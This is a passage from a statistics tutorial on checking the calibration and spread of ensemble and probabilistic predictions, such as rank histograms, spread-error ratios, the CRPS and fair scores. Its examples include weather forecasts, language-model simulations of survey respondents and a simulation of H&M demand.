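Here $F(y^-)$ is the predicted probability of an outcome strictly below $y$, and $U$ is a random number between 0 and 1. If a model assigns probabilities of 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10% to the five points and the person answers 3, the PIT value is a random number between 0.3 and 0.7. *Calibration diagnostics for point process models via the probability integral transform* (2013) applies this idea to counts of events on a map, and ranks observed counts among simulated ones with random tie-breaking when $F$ cannot be calculated.

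The variance of the PIT values summarizes dispersion. Evenly spread values have a variance of 1/12, under-dispersed predictions produce a larger variance, and over-dispersed predictions produce a smaller one. The narrow model's PIT variance is 2/12 and the constant model's is 3/12.

A tester who has only samples should still use ranks. If the tester has nine members and uses the share of them below the observation as the PIT, a matching model produces the values 0, 1/9, 2/9 and so on up to 1 equally often. Their variance is 22% above 1/12, the variance of a uniform distribution, so the model would look under-dispersed only because its ensemble is small.

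### Sample size and significance

No histogram of real data is exactly flat, and people are poor at judging by eye how much unevenness chance can produce. Heinrich had more than 15 statisticians label 432 histograms as uniform or not, and used their answers to estimate how often someone would wrongly reject a calibrated model. This happens more than a third of the time when a histogram of 100 observations has more than nine bins, or one of 60 observations has more than six. Merging neighboring ranks into fewer bins helps, but the ranks may not divide evenly, as with ten ranks and four bins. Heinrich therefore replaces each rank $r$ with $(r - 1 + U)/(M+1)$, where $U$ is again a random number between 0 and 1. These values can go into any number of equal bins, so models with different ensemble sizes can also be compared.

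A formal test should use the original ranks, since merging them discards information. The usual choice is the chi-square test. If $n_k$ of the $N$ observations have rank $k$, it computes

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{k=1}^{M+1} \frac{\big(n_k - N/(M+1)\big)^2}{N/(M+1)}$$

and compares the result with a chi-square distribution with $M$ degrees of freedom. Suppose 100 people play the giving game and their ranks under the narrow model come out exactly as expected, with 30 at each end and 5 at each rank between. Then $\chi^2 = 100$, far above the 5% limit of 16.9. The tutorial's under-dispersed forecasts, which are too narrow by a factor of 1.3, are much harder to detect. A standard power calculation shows that the test needs more than 200 cases to detect them four times out of five.

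The chi-square test also ignores the order of the ranks, so an excess at both ends counts no more than the same excess at any other two ranks. *Assessing the reliability of ensemble forecasting systems under serial dependence* (Broecker, 2018) describes how to split the statistic into components that each measure one pattern, such as a slope or a U shape. Testing only the components that correspond to plausible faults makes those faults easier to detect.

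Broecker's main concern is that the standard test assumes independent ranks. If forecasters issue a new ten-day forecast every day, one unexpected change in the weather affects several overlapping forecasts. Even a reliable system's ranks can then be correlated when they are up to nine days apart. Broecker estimates these correlations from the data and adjusts the test for them. Human data have similar dependencies. Someone who tends to agree with everything will rank high on all 15 questions of a survey, so 15,000 ranks from 1,000 people provide much less evidence than 15,000 independent ranks would. A driver recorded ten times per second produces long runs of nearly identical ranks. The tester can take one rank per person, or resample people (or drives) with all their ranks kept together, to estimate how much the plot varies by chance.

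### Comparing spread with error

The spread-error ratio rests on a simple idea: if an ensemble has the right spread, its members lie about as far from their mean as the observation does. The small difference between these distances depends on the number of members. Suppose the members and the observation are independent draws from a distribution with variance $\sigma^2$. The observation varies around the true mean with variance $\sigma^2$. The mean of the $M$ members also misses the true mean, with variance $\sigma^2/M$. The squared difference between the observation and the ensemble mean therefore averages

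$$\sigma^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{M} = \frac{M+1}{M}\,\sigma^2.$$

Fortin and colleagues proved in 2014 that the same relation holds when the members and the observation are merely exchangeable. The corrected ratio is

$$\text{spread-error ratio} = \sqrt{\frac{M+1}{M} \cdot \frac{\text{average ensemble variance}}{\text{average squared error of the ensemble mean}}},$$

where both averages run over all cases and each ensemble variance has $M-1$ in its denominator. The ratio is 1 for a reliable ensemble. Without the correction, a matching model would get 0.95 with nine members and only 0.82 with two, so the tester would mistake a small ensemble for an under-dispersed one.

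In the giving example, the people's variance is 0.0833 and the narrow model's is 0.0208. With nine members, the average squared error is 0.0833 + 0.0208/9 = 0.0856, and the ratio is

$$\sqrt{\frac{10}{9} \cdot \frac{0.0208}{0.0856}} = 0.52.$$

The constant model has a ratio of 0 and a matching model has a ratio of 1.

Unlike the histogram, the ratio summarizes the spread in one number and needs no rule for ties. But it treats the points on an answer scale as equally spaced and depends only on averages and variances. A model that gives 0.21 half the time and 0.79 the other half has the same mean and standard deviation as the people in the example, so its ratio is 1 even though it produces only two amounts. The rank histogram shows the fault, with 21% of the observations at each end rank and only 1% at each rank next to the ends.

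A low ratio can also come from bias. Rozet, Ohana and colleagues (2025) therefore read a ratio below 1 as a sign that the ensemble is biased or under-dispersed in *Lost in Latent Space*, their study of AI models that simulate fluids and other physical systems. If nine members have the right spread but their average is half a standard deviation too high, the ratio falls to 0.90. Subtracting the average bias before computing the ratio prevents this if the bias is the same in all cases.

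Weather forecasters also subtract the variance of measurement error from the squared error, because the ensemble represents the true temperature without thermometer error. For human behavior, whether to make this correction depends on what the model is meant to reproduce. If it is meant to reproduce recorded answers, slips and careless answers are part of the reference behavior, and their variance should not be subtracted.

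### How faulty models pass

*Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (Hamill, 2001) shows that unreliable ensembles can produce a flat histogram, and that a U shape can come from bias that differs between situations rather than from too little spread.

Gneiting and colleagues rebuilt one of Hamill's examples as a simulation. A third of the forecasts are half a standard deviation too high, a third are half a standard deviation too low, and a third have a standard deviation 1.3 times too large. Although every forecast is wrong, the cumulative distribution of the PIT values differs from a uniform one by at most 0.0032, because the biased forecasts move PIT values toward the ends and the wide forecasts move them toward the middle. The scores tutorial assigns the same three faults to a city, a hill and a valley. The pooled plot is almost flat, but it slopes when the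 city counts ten times as much as the other two places.

The same problems arise with groups of people. Suppose the players in the giving game belong to two equally large groups. Shares in group A are spread evenly from 0 to 0.5 and those in group B from 0.5 to 1, so the overall distribution is the familiar even spread from 0 to 1. Three models each produce nine members per player:

| Model | Pooled histogram | Pooled spread-error ratio | Histogram for group A |
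|---|---|---|---|
| Matches each group | Flat | 1 | Flat |
| Gives everyone the overall distribution | Flat | 1 | Falls from 20% at rank 1 to almost 0 at rank 10 |
| Has the two groups the wrong way round | 50% at each end | 0.29 | Everyone at rank 1 |

The model that swaps the groups produces exactly the same pooled plot as the constant model, even though each of its ensembles has the right spread. A developer who trusted the plot might raise the temperature, which would leave the groups swapped.

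The model that gives everyone the overall distribution is like a survey simulation that gives every demographic group the national distribution. It passes both pooled tests, as does the climatological forecaster that Gneiting and colleagues describe, but that doesn't make it a good predictor. In the scores tutorial, the climatological forecaster has a flat histogram, while four others have visible faults in spread or average. Yet those four score between 0.57 and 0.59 on the CRPS, a measure of forecast quality for which lower is better, and the climatological forecaster scores 0.80.

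Only the histogram shows the model's fault here, even when the groups are separated. Within group A, the model's average is 0.25 too high, which increases the error, but its spread is too large by exactly the amount that compensates, so the spread-error ratio is again 1.

Such compensation is a general possibility. Dirkson and Buehner show that, on average, the corrected ensemble variance minus the squared error equals

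$$-(\Delta\mu)^2 + \Delta\sigma^2 - 2\,\Delta\Sigma.$$

Here $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the average member and the average observation, and $\Delta\sigma^2$ is the difference between their variances over all cases. $\Delta\Sigma$ is the covariance between two members for the same case, minus the covariance between a member and the observation. All three terms are zero for a reliable ensemble, but nonzero terms can also sum to zero.

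In one of their experiments, the ensemble members have the right average, but their variance over all cases is 4, while the truth's variance is 1. With 50 members and 100,000 cases, the rank histogram is flat and the spread equals the error, but the individual forecasts are poor. When the ensemble mean is 2, the truth averages only about 1.1. When the ensemble mean is near 0, the truth stays much closer to it than the members do. The histogram is still flat because some cases have too many observations near the middle of the ensemble and others have too many near the ends, and the two errors cancel out.

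The survey counterpart is a model that exaggerates the differences between groups, as Chen and colleagues found for political views and confidence in banks. The error would be in the same direction, with simulated conservatives and liberals too extreme, yet the pooled plot could still be flat. Dirkson and Buehner recommend checking three quantities separately. The members and the observations should have the same mean and the same variance over all cases, and the correlation between two members for the same case should equal the correlation between a member and the observation. In the experiment, these correlations are 0.83 and 0.90.

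Plotting separate histograms for each group and each kind of situation exposes most of these faults. *EnScale* (2025), which presents an AI model that adds local detail to coarse climate simulations, plots a histogram for each location for this reason. It summarizes them by adding up each histogram's absolute deviations from a flat one and averaging the sums over locations. The narrow model's deviations add up to 0.8. Even a matching model has a sum of about 0.24 with ten ranks and 100 observations, so a sum is hard to interpret without the value expected for a matching model at the same sample size.

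Finer groups leave fewer observations in each plot, and testing 20 groups at the 5% level produces one false alarm on average, so it makes sense to choose the groups in advance. Sorting cases by the ensemble mean can expose exaggeration, but it introduces an error when ensembles are small. An ensemble with a high mean is often high by chance, so the observation tends to rank low even for a perfect model. The tester can avoid this by sorting on a second set of samples that isn't used for the ranking.

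### An AI weather ensemble

Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, modified Aardvark Weather, an AI model that computes a single forecast directly from satellite, station and balloon measurements. They added random noise to the part that estimates the current weather, and randomly switched off connections in the part that predicts later weather from that estimate. Seven estimates of the current weather, with seven forecasts from each, make an ensemble of 49 members.

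Averaged over six variables such as temperature, wind and pressure, the spread-error ratio was 1.03 after one day, 0.95 after five days and 0.93 after ten, so the ensemble became slightly under-dispersed in longer forecasts. The initial estimates of the current weather were much too similar to one another, with a ratio of 0.60. At weather stations, the ratio for temperature was between 0.84 and 0.93, depending on how far ahead the forecast reached, and the rank histograms also showed mild under-dispersion. A map of the stations showed it nearly everywhere, not just in a few regions.

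An ensemble can have a better ratio of spread to error than another and still be less accurate. After one day, ECMWF's operational ensemble was over-dispersed, with a ratio of 1.24, while the AI ensemble's ratio was closer to 1. But the AI ensemble's CRPS was 71% worse. Its members were further from the truth and also further from one another, so the ratio stayed near 1.

Adding random variation doesn't always produce enough spread. Price and colleagues compared GenCast with an ensemble made from GraphCast, an AI model that gives only one forecast for a given starting state. They varied the starting state to get different forecasts, and added extra noise when the usual variations were too small. The GraphCast ensemble still had ratios of spread to error below 1 and U-shaped rank histograms, while GenCast's ratios were usually close to 1 and its histograms tended to be flat. A language model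 at temperature 0 is like GraphCast, since all variety in its answers has to come from different personas or prompts.

*A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues, 2026) found that five AI climate models were also under-dispersed for temperature over land between 1979 and 2014, while five physics-based models were over-dispersed, and by a larger margin. The variance between runs of the same model averaged 2.37 squared degrees for the AI models and 2.84 for the physics-based ones. Landsberg and colleagues computed the PIT from one long-run distribution per place, without separating the months, so their result describes the overall range of the simulated climate, not whether the ensemble was right in any particular month. The AI models also had an advantage because they had trained on the same years of data that were used as the truth.

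### Applying the tests to language models

It is unclear how much published work applies rank histograms to language models or to policies. The survey simulations described so far compare distributions directly or correlate simulated answers with real ones. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) recommends several checks for models that stand in for people, but none of them uses ranks. One is to plot the model's bias for each experimental condition. Another is to look for skew, outliers and uneven accuracy in the differences between the model's responses and people's. A third is to repeat the comparison with reworded prompts and shuffled answer options.

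Some existing datasets already contain what a rank histogram requires. One answer per persona would be useless for measuring spread, because an observation can only lie above or below a single member. But Suchecki and Florès put each question to 1,000 of their personas three times, and three answers give four possible ranks. Their published variances also permit a rough estimate of the spread-error ratio. The variance between GPT-5-mini's runs was 12% of the variance that the profiles leave unexplained among real people. Even if the model's average answer for each profile were as accurate as the profile allows, the ratio with three runs would be about

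$$\sqrt{\frac{4}{3} \cdot \frac{0.12}{1 + 0.12/3}} = 0.39.$$

Any bias would lower it further. The corresponding rank histogram would have a strong U shape.

This low ratio is a fault if each persona represents everyone who could share its profile. If each persona represents one person, even a good simulation is likely to produce a U shape, and the tester should instead build each ensemble from several different personas with the same profile, taking one answer from each. With nine personas for each of 1,000 respondents, this takes 9,000 calls per question.

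## Proper scoring rules: rating a distribution against single outcomes

Rank histograms and spread-error ratios describe many cases together, and a model that predicts the overall human distribution for every person passes both. A scoring rule gives each predicted distribution a penalty based on the one answer that the person gave, and the model with the lowest average penalty ranks first. Accuracy and average distance also score case by case, but both can rank a model with no variation above one that matches the human distribution perfectly. Proper scoring rules never rank a wrong distribution above the true one on average.

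### Proper and improper scores

Write $S(P, y)$ for the penalty when the model gives the distribution $P$ and the person answers $y$. Suppose people's answers really follow the distribution $Q$. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a score proper if

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim Q}\,S(Q, y) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim Q}\,S(P, y)$$

for all $P$ and $Q$. (They treat high scores as good, so their inequality points the other way.) The score is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when $P = Q$, so that every wrong distribution does worse than the true one. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), these rules became a standard way to assess forecasts in meteorology, economics and psychology during the 1970s.

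The simplest strictly proper score is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. For a yes-or-no question it is $(p - y)^2$, where $p$ is the model's probability of yes and $y$ is 1 for yes and 0 for no. If a share $\pi$ of people answer yes, the average penalty is

$$\pi(1-p)^2 + (1-\pi)p^2 = (p - \pi)^2 + \pi(1-\pi).$$

The model has no influence on $\pi(1-\pi)$, and $(p-\pi)^2$ is zero only if $p = \pi$. When 70% of people answer yes, the matching model scores 0.21 and the majority model 0.30, which is the opposite of their order by accuracy. For questions with more options, the Brier score adds up the squared differences over all of them:

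$$\sum_k \big(P(k) - \mathbf{1}\{y = k\}\big)^2,$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{y = k\}$ is 1 if the person chose option $k$ and 0 otherwise. For a yes-or-no question this counts both options, so it is twice $(p-y)^2$.

Accuracy can be proper or improper, depending on how the tester computes it. If the model's most probable answer counts as its guess, accuracy is proper but not strictly proper, since the matching model and the majority model both guess yes and get 70%. If the guess is a random sample from the model, expected accuracy equals the average probability the model gave to people's actual answers. Gneiting and Raftery call this the linear score and show that it is improper.

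Gneiting and Raftery also show how much harm an improper score can do. They used 16,015 two-day forecasts of air pressure from a five-member ensemble at the University of Washington. The ensemble was under-dispersed, with a typical error of 3.30 millibars and a spread of only 2.13. They replaced each ensemble with a normal distribution around its mean, multiplied the standard deviation by a factor $r$, and looked for the $r$ with the best average score. Since the errors were 1.55 times as large as the spread, $r$ should be above 1. The best $r$ was between 1.62 and 2.41 under four proper scores, but 0.05 under the linear score and 0.02 under a variant that credits the probability within one millibar of the observation. A developer who chose a language model's temperature with an improper score like these would remove nearly all the variation in its answers. Scoring simulated drivers by the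 average distance between simulated and recorded paths also favors too little variation.

### The log score and answers that no sample hits

The log score, $-\log P(y)$, depends only on the probability that the model gave to the observed answer. It is strictly proper. If the true distribution is $Q$, the average penalty for a wrong distribution $P$ exceeds the minimum by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_y Q(y)\log\frac{Q(y)}{P(y)}$. Base models learn to predict text by minimizing the same penalty on each token.

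If a model gives an answer a probability of zero and someone chooses that answer, the penalty is infinite. This may be fair if the model stated 0%, but when a tester estimates the probability from samples, the samples can easily miss an answer by chance. On the Family Feud question, 2% of people say billboards. If a tester draws 50 answers from a model that matches people perfectly, there is a 36% chance that none of them is billboards. A single respondent who says billboards then makes the model's average penalty infinite.

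A common repair is to add a small number to every option's count before computing the shares, but the result depends heavily on the number added. With five possible answers and 50 samples, none of them billboards, adding 1 to each count gives a penalty of 4.0 for billboards, while adding 0.01 gives 8.5. A forecast of the true share, 2%, would get a penalty of 3.9. It is better to compute the log score from token probabilities or stated percentages, and to score samples with the Brier score or the CRPS.

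For numerical answers, the tester can fit a normal distribution to the members and use its density as $P(y)$. *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (Siegert, Ferro and Stephenson, 2014) shows that the resulting score favors large ensembles over small ones from the same model, and derives a version without this bias. Densities also cause a problem when people prefer round numbers. If many players give exactly half of their money, a model can improve its log score without limit by putting an ever narrower spike at 0.5. Gneiting and Raftery report that this happened in a 2005 forecasting competition. Scores that use cumulative probabilities, such as the CRPS, avoid the problem.

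### The CRPS

The continuous ranked probability score, which Matheson and Winkler introduced in 1976, is

$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}\big)^2\, dz,$$

where $F(z)$ is the model's probability of an answer of at most $z$. For each threshold $z$, the formula asks whether the person's answer was at most $z$, computes the Brier score for that yes-or-no question, and adds up the results over all thresholds.

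On a five-point scale, the integral becomes a sum over the points. Suppose a person answers 5. A model certain of 4 gets a CRPS of 1, and a model certain of 1 gets a CRPS of 4. The Brier score is 2 for both because it ignores how far apart the options are. The Brier score therefore suits options without an order, such as magazines and newspapers, while the CRPS suits scales and amounts.

An equivalent formula is easier to use with samples:

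$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \mathbb{E}|X - y| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|X - X'|,$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are two independent answers from the model. The term $\mathbb{E}|X - y|$ penalizes distance from the person's answer. As Leban (2025), in *Energy-Tweedie*, explains, a model could minimize it alone by collapsing to a single point. The term $\tfrac{1}{2}\mathbb{E}|X - X'|$ gives credit for spread, and the factor of one half makes the true distribution the best choice on average. The energy score extends this formula to answers with several components.

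In the giving example, the two terms produce these results:

| | Average distance from a person's share | Average distance between two of the model's answers | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching model | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.167 |
| Narrow model | 0.271 | 0.167 | 0.1875 |
| Constant model | 0.250 | 0 | 0.250 |

The CRPS ranks the models correctly, in the reverse of their order by average distance. The model that gives 0.21 half the time and 0.79 the other half has a perfect spread-error ratio, but its CRPS is 0.189, slightly worse than the narrow model's.

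The CRPS has the same unit as the answers, and for a model that always gives one number it equals the absolute error. But even the matching model scores 0.167 rather than 0, because people differ and no distribution can be close to all of them. In general, a wrong distribution exceeds this minimum by

$$\int \big(F(z) - G(z)\big)^2\, dz,$$

where $G$ is the true cumulative distribution.

Every strictly proper score ranks the true distribution best, but two such scores can rank a pair of wrong distributions differently. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) illustrates this with two models that each predict a single number. The first is always off by 0.1, while the second is exactly right except in a small range, where it is off by 2. Scores whose penalty grows slowly with the size of an error rank the second model higher, and scores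 whose penalty grows quickly rank the first higher. The difference can be large in practice. *ScoringBench* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) cites a 2013 study by Merkle and Steyvers in which rankings by the Brier score and the log score had a correlation of only 0.15. A tester should therefore choose the score before seeing the results, based on which errors matter for the intended use.

### Scoring a few samples fairly

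With $M$ sampled members $x_1, \dots, x_M$, the obvious estimate of the CRPS is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i} |x_i - y| \;-\; \frac{1}{2M^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |x_i - x_j|.$$

The double sum includes each member's distance from itself, which is always zero. The estimate therefore gives too little credit for spread, which costs widely spread models the most. In the giving example, the average results would be:

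| Members per person | Matching model | Narrow model | Constant model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.271 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.222 | 0.215 | 0.250 |
| 9 | 0.185 | 0.197 | 0.250 |
| Unlimited | 0.167 | 0.1875 | 0.250 |

With three members, the narrow model beats the perfect one. With one member, the estimate is simply the average distance.

Ferro (2014), in *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts*, calculates how strong this preference for narrow ensembles is when the observations follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The ordinary CRPS is then lowest for members with a standard deviation of 0.38 if there are two of them, 0.63 if there are four and 0.79 if there are eight. Ferro calls a score fair if its average is best when the members come from the same distribution as the observation. Replacing $2M^2$ with $2M(M-1)$ makes the CRPS fair, because only $M(M-1)$ of the pairs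 consist of two different members. The fair estimate averages 0.167, 0.1875 and 0.250 for the three models of giving, whatever the number of members. The fair Brier score, when $i$ of the $M$ members say yes, is

$$\left(\frac{i}{M} - y\right)^2 - \frac{i(M-i)}{M^2(M-1)}.$$

Ferro shows that every fair score for a single member is trivial, so at least two members are necessary, and one answer per persona is not enough here either. Fair scores can look odd for individual cases, so only averages over many cases are meaningful. With two members, for example, the fair CRPS is 0 whenever the observation lies between them, even if they are far apart.

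The ordinary estimate is still useful when the samples are the whole forecast, as when a company asks nine simulated customers and acts on their answers. The Python package scoringrules uses the ordinary version by default for this reason, according to its documentation page *Ensemble forecasts*. A tester who wants to judge the model behind the samples has to select the fair version.

Fair scores also assume that the members are independent. That holds for separate conversations but not for a list of answers in one reply. If the model avoids repeating itself, the members differ more than independent draws would. The fair Brier score is then too low on average, especially for models that split their answers evenly, so it can favor over-dispersed models. Ferro shows that no useful fair score exists for some kinds of dependence.

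### Splitting a score into reliability, resolution and uncertainty

An average score mixes the model's faults with the difficulty of the question. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy found a way to separate them for the Brier score, which Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2023), in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*, describe as a comparison of three averages. $\bar S$ is the model's own score. To get $\bar S_C$, the tester replaces each probability with the actual share of yes answers among all cases where the model gave that probability, and computes the score again. To get $\bar S_R$, the tester gives every case the overall share of yes answers. Then

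$$\bar S = \underbrace{(\bar S - \bar S_C)}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{(\bar S_R - \bar S_C)}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar S_R}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

Reliability measures miscalibration, so lower is better despite the name. Resolution measures how well the model separates cases with different outcomes, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on how the people behave.

In the hypothetical case from Wu and Bodhwani, 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group prefer option A. Four models would get these Brier scores:

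| Model's probabilities for the two groups | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% (correct) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 95% and 5% (exaggerated) | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 20% and 80% (wrong way round) | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.52 |

The fifty-fifty model is calibrated but has no resolution, because it gives everyone the same probability. The exaggerating model scores better despite its miscalibration, because its probabilities lean the right way for each group. The model with the groups reversed also has full resolution, because its probabilities distinguish the groups perfectly, and someone with human data could correct them by relabeling.

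The same recipe works for the log score. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) applies both versions to forecasts of solar flares, where the uncertainty is 0.211 for the Brier score and 0.614 for the log score. A Brier score of 0.2 or a log score of 0.6 would therefore be only slightly better than the score from always forecasting the overall frequency.

The CRPS is harder to split because a model that gives a whole distribution rarely gives exactly the same one twice. Each group of identical forecasts then contains one person, so the recalibrated forecast is that person's actual answer and $\bar S_C$ is 0 for any model. Arnold and colleagues avoid this by recalibrating under the assumption that people's answers tend to be higher where the model's distribution is higher. This assumption is natural for weather forecasts, but a model that predicts higher answers for the group that actually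 gives lower ones would get a resolution of zero, even though its forecasts distinguish the two groups.

### Comparing a model with a baseline

Questions differ in how much they divide people, so a CRPS of 0.2 may be good on one question and poor on another. A skill score expresses the result relative to a reference forecast. If a perfect forecast scores 0, as with the Brier score and the CRPS, the formula is

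$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\bar S_{\text{model}}}{\bar S_{\text{reference}}}.$$

Weather forecasters usually take the long-run distribution for the place and season as the reference. For people, the equivalent is the overall human distribution of answers. That distribution has a CRPS of 0.167 in the giving example, so the narrow model has a skill of −0.125 and the constant model has a skill of −0.5.

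A model that reproduces the overall distribution perfectly has a skill of 0, because that distribution is the reference. Positive skill requires information about the individual cases. If half the players give answers between 0 and 0.5 and the other half between 0.5 and 1, a model that matches each group's distribution has a CRPS of 0.083 and a skill of 0.5. A skill of 1 would require predicting every person's exact answer, which is not a sensible target for a simulated population.

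Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. Murphy showed in 1973 that, for skill scores based on the Brier score, the gain from misreporting becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. When all models are tested on the same cases, testers can rank them by their average proper score and use skill scores only to describe the results.

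*OpenEstimate* (2025), a benchmark of language models' estimates of real-world quantities, instead divides the model's CRPS by that of a statistical estimate from a small sample of real data. In a simulation of people, this kind of comparison shows how many real respondents it takes to forecast as well as the model. If a researcher uses the shares from $n$ players of the giving game as the forecast for everyone else, the expected CRPS is $0.167 + 0.167/n$. The narrow model's CRPS of 0.1875 matches a forecast from eight players, and the constant model's 0.25 matches a forecast from two.

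Strong baselines can change how good a model looks. Chen and colleagues had models state percentages for answers to the General Social Survey, and these came close to the overall human distribution. But when they scored the percentages against individual answers with the log and Brier scores, the models at best tied with simple baselines (the overall distribution of answers or a lookup table by demographics) and usually did worse, even though the demographic profiles they were given made positive skill possible.

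### Why a score needs other tests beside it

Two models with different faults can have the same score. Suppose a generous model spreads its shares evenly from 0.25 to 1. Its average is too high by 0.125, while the narrow model's average is correct, yet both have a CRPS of 0.1875. Their rank histograms differ. With nine members, the generous model has 32.5% of the observations at the lowest rank and 7.5% at each of the others, while the narrow model has 30% at each end. Workshop slides hosted by the World Climate Research Programme recommend using other methods alongside scores because a score doesn't show the direction of a bias.

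Detecting small differences between scores also requires many cases. By a standard power calculation, a tester needs to score the matching and narrow models on the same 38 or so people to detect the difference 80% of the time. This assumes the tester knows both models' full distributions, since sampling only a few members adds noise. A model half as far off at each end, with shares from 0.125 to 0.875, exceeds the minimum CRPS by a quarter as much, and detecting this smaller difference takes about 140 people.

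Both models should be tested on the same people. Some people are hard for any model to predict, and this difficulty cancels out when the tester compares the two penalties person by person. If each model had its own group, comparing the matching model with the narrow one would take about 360 people per group instead of 38 in total. Several answers from one person are not independent cases either. *ScoringBench* deals with a similar problem by averaging all scores within a dataset before testing for differences, and a tester can average each person's scores in the same way.

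### A virtual population of H&M customers

*LLM-Powered Virtual Population for Demand Simulation and Pricing* (Huang and Wang, 2026) used both the CRPS and the PIT to test a simulation of shoppers. The simulation was meant to predict how many people would buy a product on a given day at a given price, including prices the shop had never tried. A retailer may want the whole distribution of sales because the price with the highest expected revenue may not be the one that does best on bad days.

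Huang and Wang used online trouser sales from the clothing company H&M between September 2018 and September 2019, and kept the 100 best-selling products that had sold at five or more different prices. They grouped past customers by age, purchase frequency, usual price and favorite product category, and turned the 50 largest groups into personas. They added one persona that never buys anything, to represent people who see a product but have no interest in it.

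For each persona and product, GPT-5-mini received the persona's description, the product's name, text description and photo, and a list of prices. It output the probability that the persona would buy at each price. In the paper's example, it gave a frequent trouser buyer aged 25 to 34 a 95% chance of buying a pair of skinny jeans at $11.99 and a 64% chance at $19.99. These probabilities are far too high for ordinary shoppers, but the persona that never buys can bring the average down.

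The model of demand combines the stated probabilities $q_k$ into one purchase probability, $q = \sum_k \alpha_k q_k$, and assumes that each of $N$ visitors buys independently with that probability. Daily demand then follows a binomial distribution. Huang and Wang chose the weights $\alpha_k$ and the number of visitors $N$ by maximum likelihood, which is the same as minimizing the log score on past sales. The data contain no days without a sale, so they used the probability of each sales figure given at least one purchase. A calibrated version also adjusts GPT-5-mini's probabilities with the formula

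$$\log\frac{q'}{1-q'} = a + b\,\log\frac{q}{1-q}, \qquad b > 0,$$

which can shift and stretch them but keeps their order.

There were two statistical baselines. The embedding model has the same personas and binomial distribution, but replaces GPT-5-mini with a logistic regression on the price and on numerical summaries of the products and personas from an image-and-text model. The normal model predicts average demand from the price and the product summary, and assumes the same spread everywhere. Huang and Wang fitted all models on 60 products, tested them on the other 40, and averaged the results over ten random splits:

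| Model | CRPS | Largest PIT deviation | Mean absolute error | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, calibrated | 0.94 | 0.30 | 1.38 | 1.79 |
| GPT-5-mini, uncalibrated | 1.00 | 0.32 | 1.44 | 1.87 |
| Embedding model | 0.99 | 0.32 | 1.44 | 1.86 |
| Normal model | 1.19 | 0.43 | 1.46 | 1.86 |

The PIT deviation is the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the randomized PIT values and a uniform one. The two error columns measure only how accurate the predicted average is. The normal model does about as well as the embedding model on those columns, but its CRPS is 20% higher, so the two models differ mainly in the shape and spread of their predicted distributions.

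The calibrated simulation did best on every measure, with a CRPS about 5% below the embedding model's. Without calibration, GPT-5-mini's probabilities gave no advantage. The reliability of the 5% difference is hard to judge because the published averages have no standard errors and the ten splits reuse the same 100 products. The comparison also omits the simplest baseline, the overall distribution of daily sales, so the results don't show whether any of the models has positive skill as meteorologists define it.

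Even the best model was poorly calibrated. Its PIT deviation was 0.30, compared with 0.25 for the narrow model in the giving example. A PIT histogram would have shown whether the predictions were too narrow, too wide or off-center, which the deviation alone can't show. They may have been too narrow, because the binomial model assumes the same number of visitors for every product on every day, whereas real traffic varies with weekends, promotions and the season. Most of the spread in this simulation comes from that assumption and not from GPT-5-mini, which only supplies probabilities.

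Huang and Wang also tested how much data the method needs to choose good prices. Since nobody knows how the products would have sold at other prices, they fitted the calibrated model to 60 products and treated it as the truth. They used it to generate artificial sales for 25 products, fitted a new model to some of these sales, and used the new model to set prices for the remaining 15 products. With about 73 sales records, fewer than three per product, the chosen prices earned over 90% of the best possible expected revenue and 87% of the best possible average revenue in the worst quarter of outcomes. But the artificial customers followed the same kind of model that was used to set the prices, so real customers could respond quite differently.

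## Answers with several parts, and free text

A survey respondent usually answers many questions, and a simulation can match people on every one of them while getting the combinations wrong. Take two yes-or-no questions that each split people 50/50. If people's two answers are independent, a quarter say yes twice, half say yes once and a quarter never do, so the number of yes answers has a variance of 0.5. Now suppose a model always gives the same answer to both questions, yes twice or no twice with equal probability. Its number of yes answers is 0 or 2, with a variance of 1. In general,

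$$\operatorname{Var}(y_1 + y_2) = \operatorname{Var}(y_1) + \operatorname{Var}(y_2) + 2\operatorname{Cov}(y_1, y_2).$$

Tests of single questions measure only $\operatorname{Var}(y_1)$ and $\operatorname{Var}(y_2)$, which are 0.25 for both the people and the model. The model therefore passes on each question, even though half of all people answer yes to one and no to the other, and the model never does. If the questions were about two policies, a political party using this model would estimate that 50% of voters support both, when the true figure is 25%.

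### Pre-ranks

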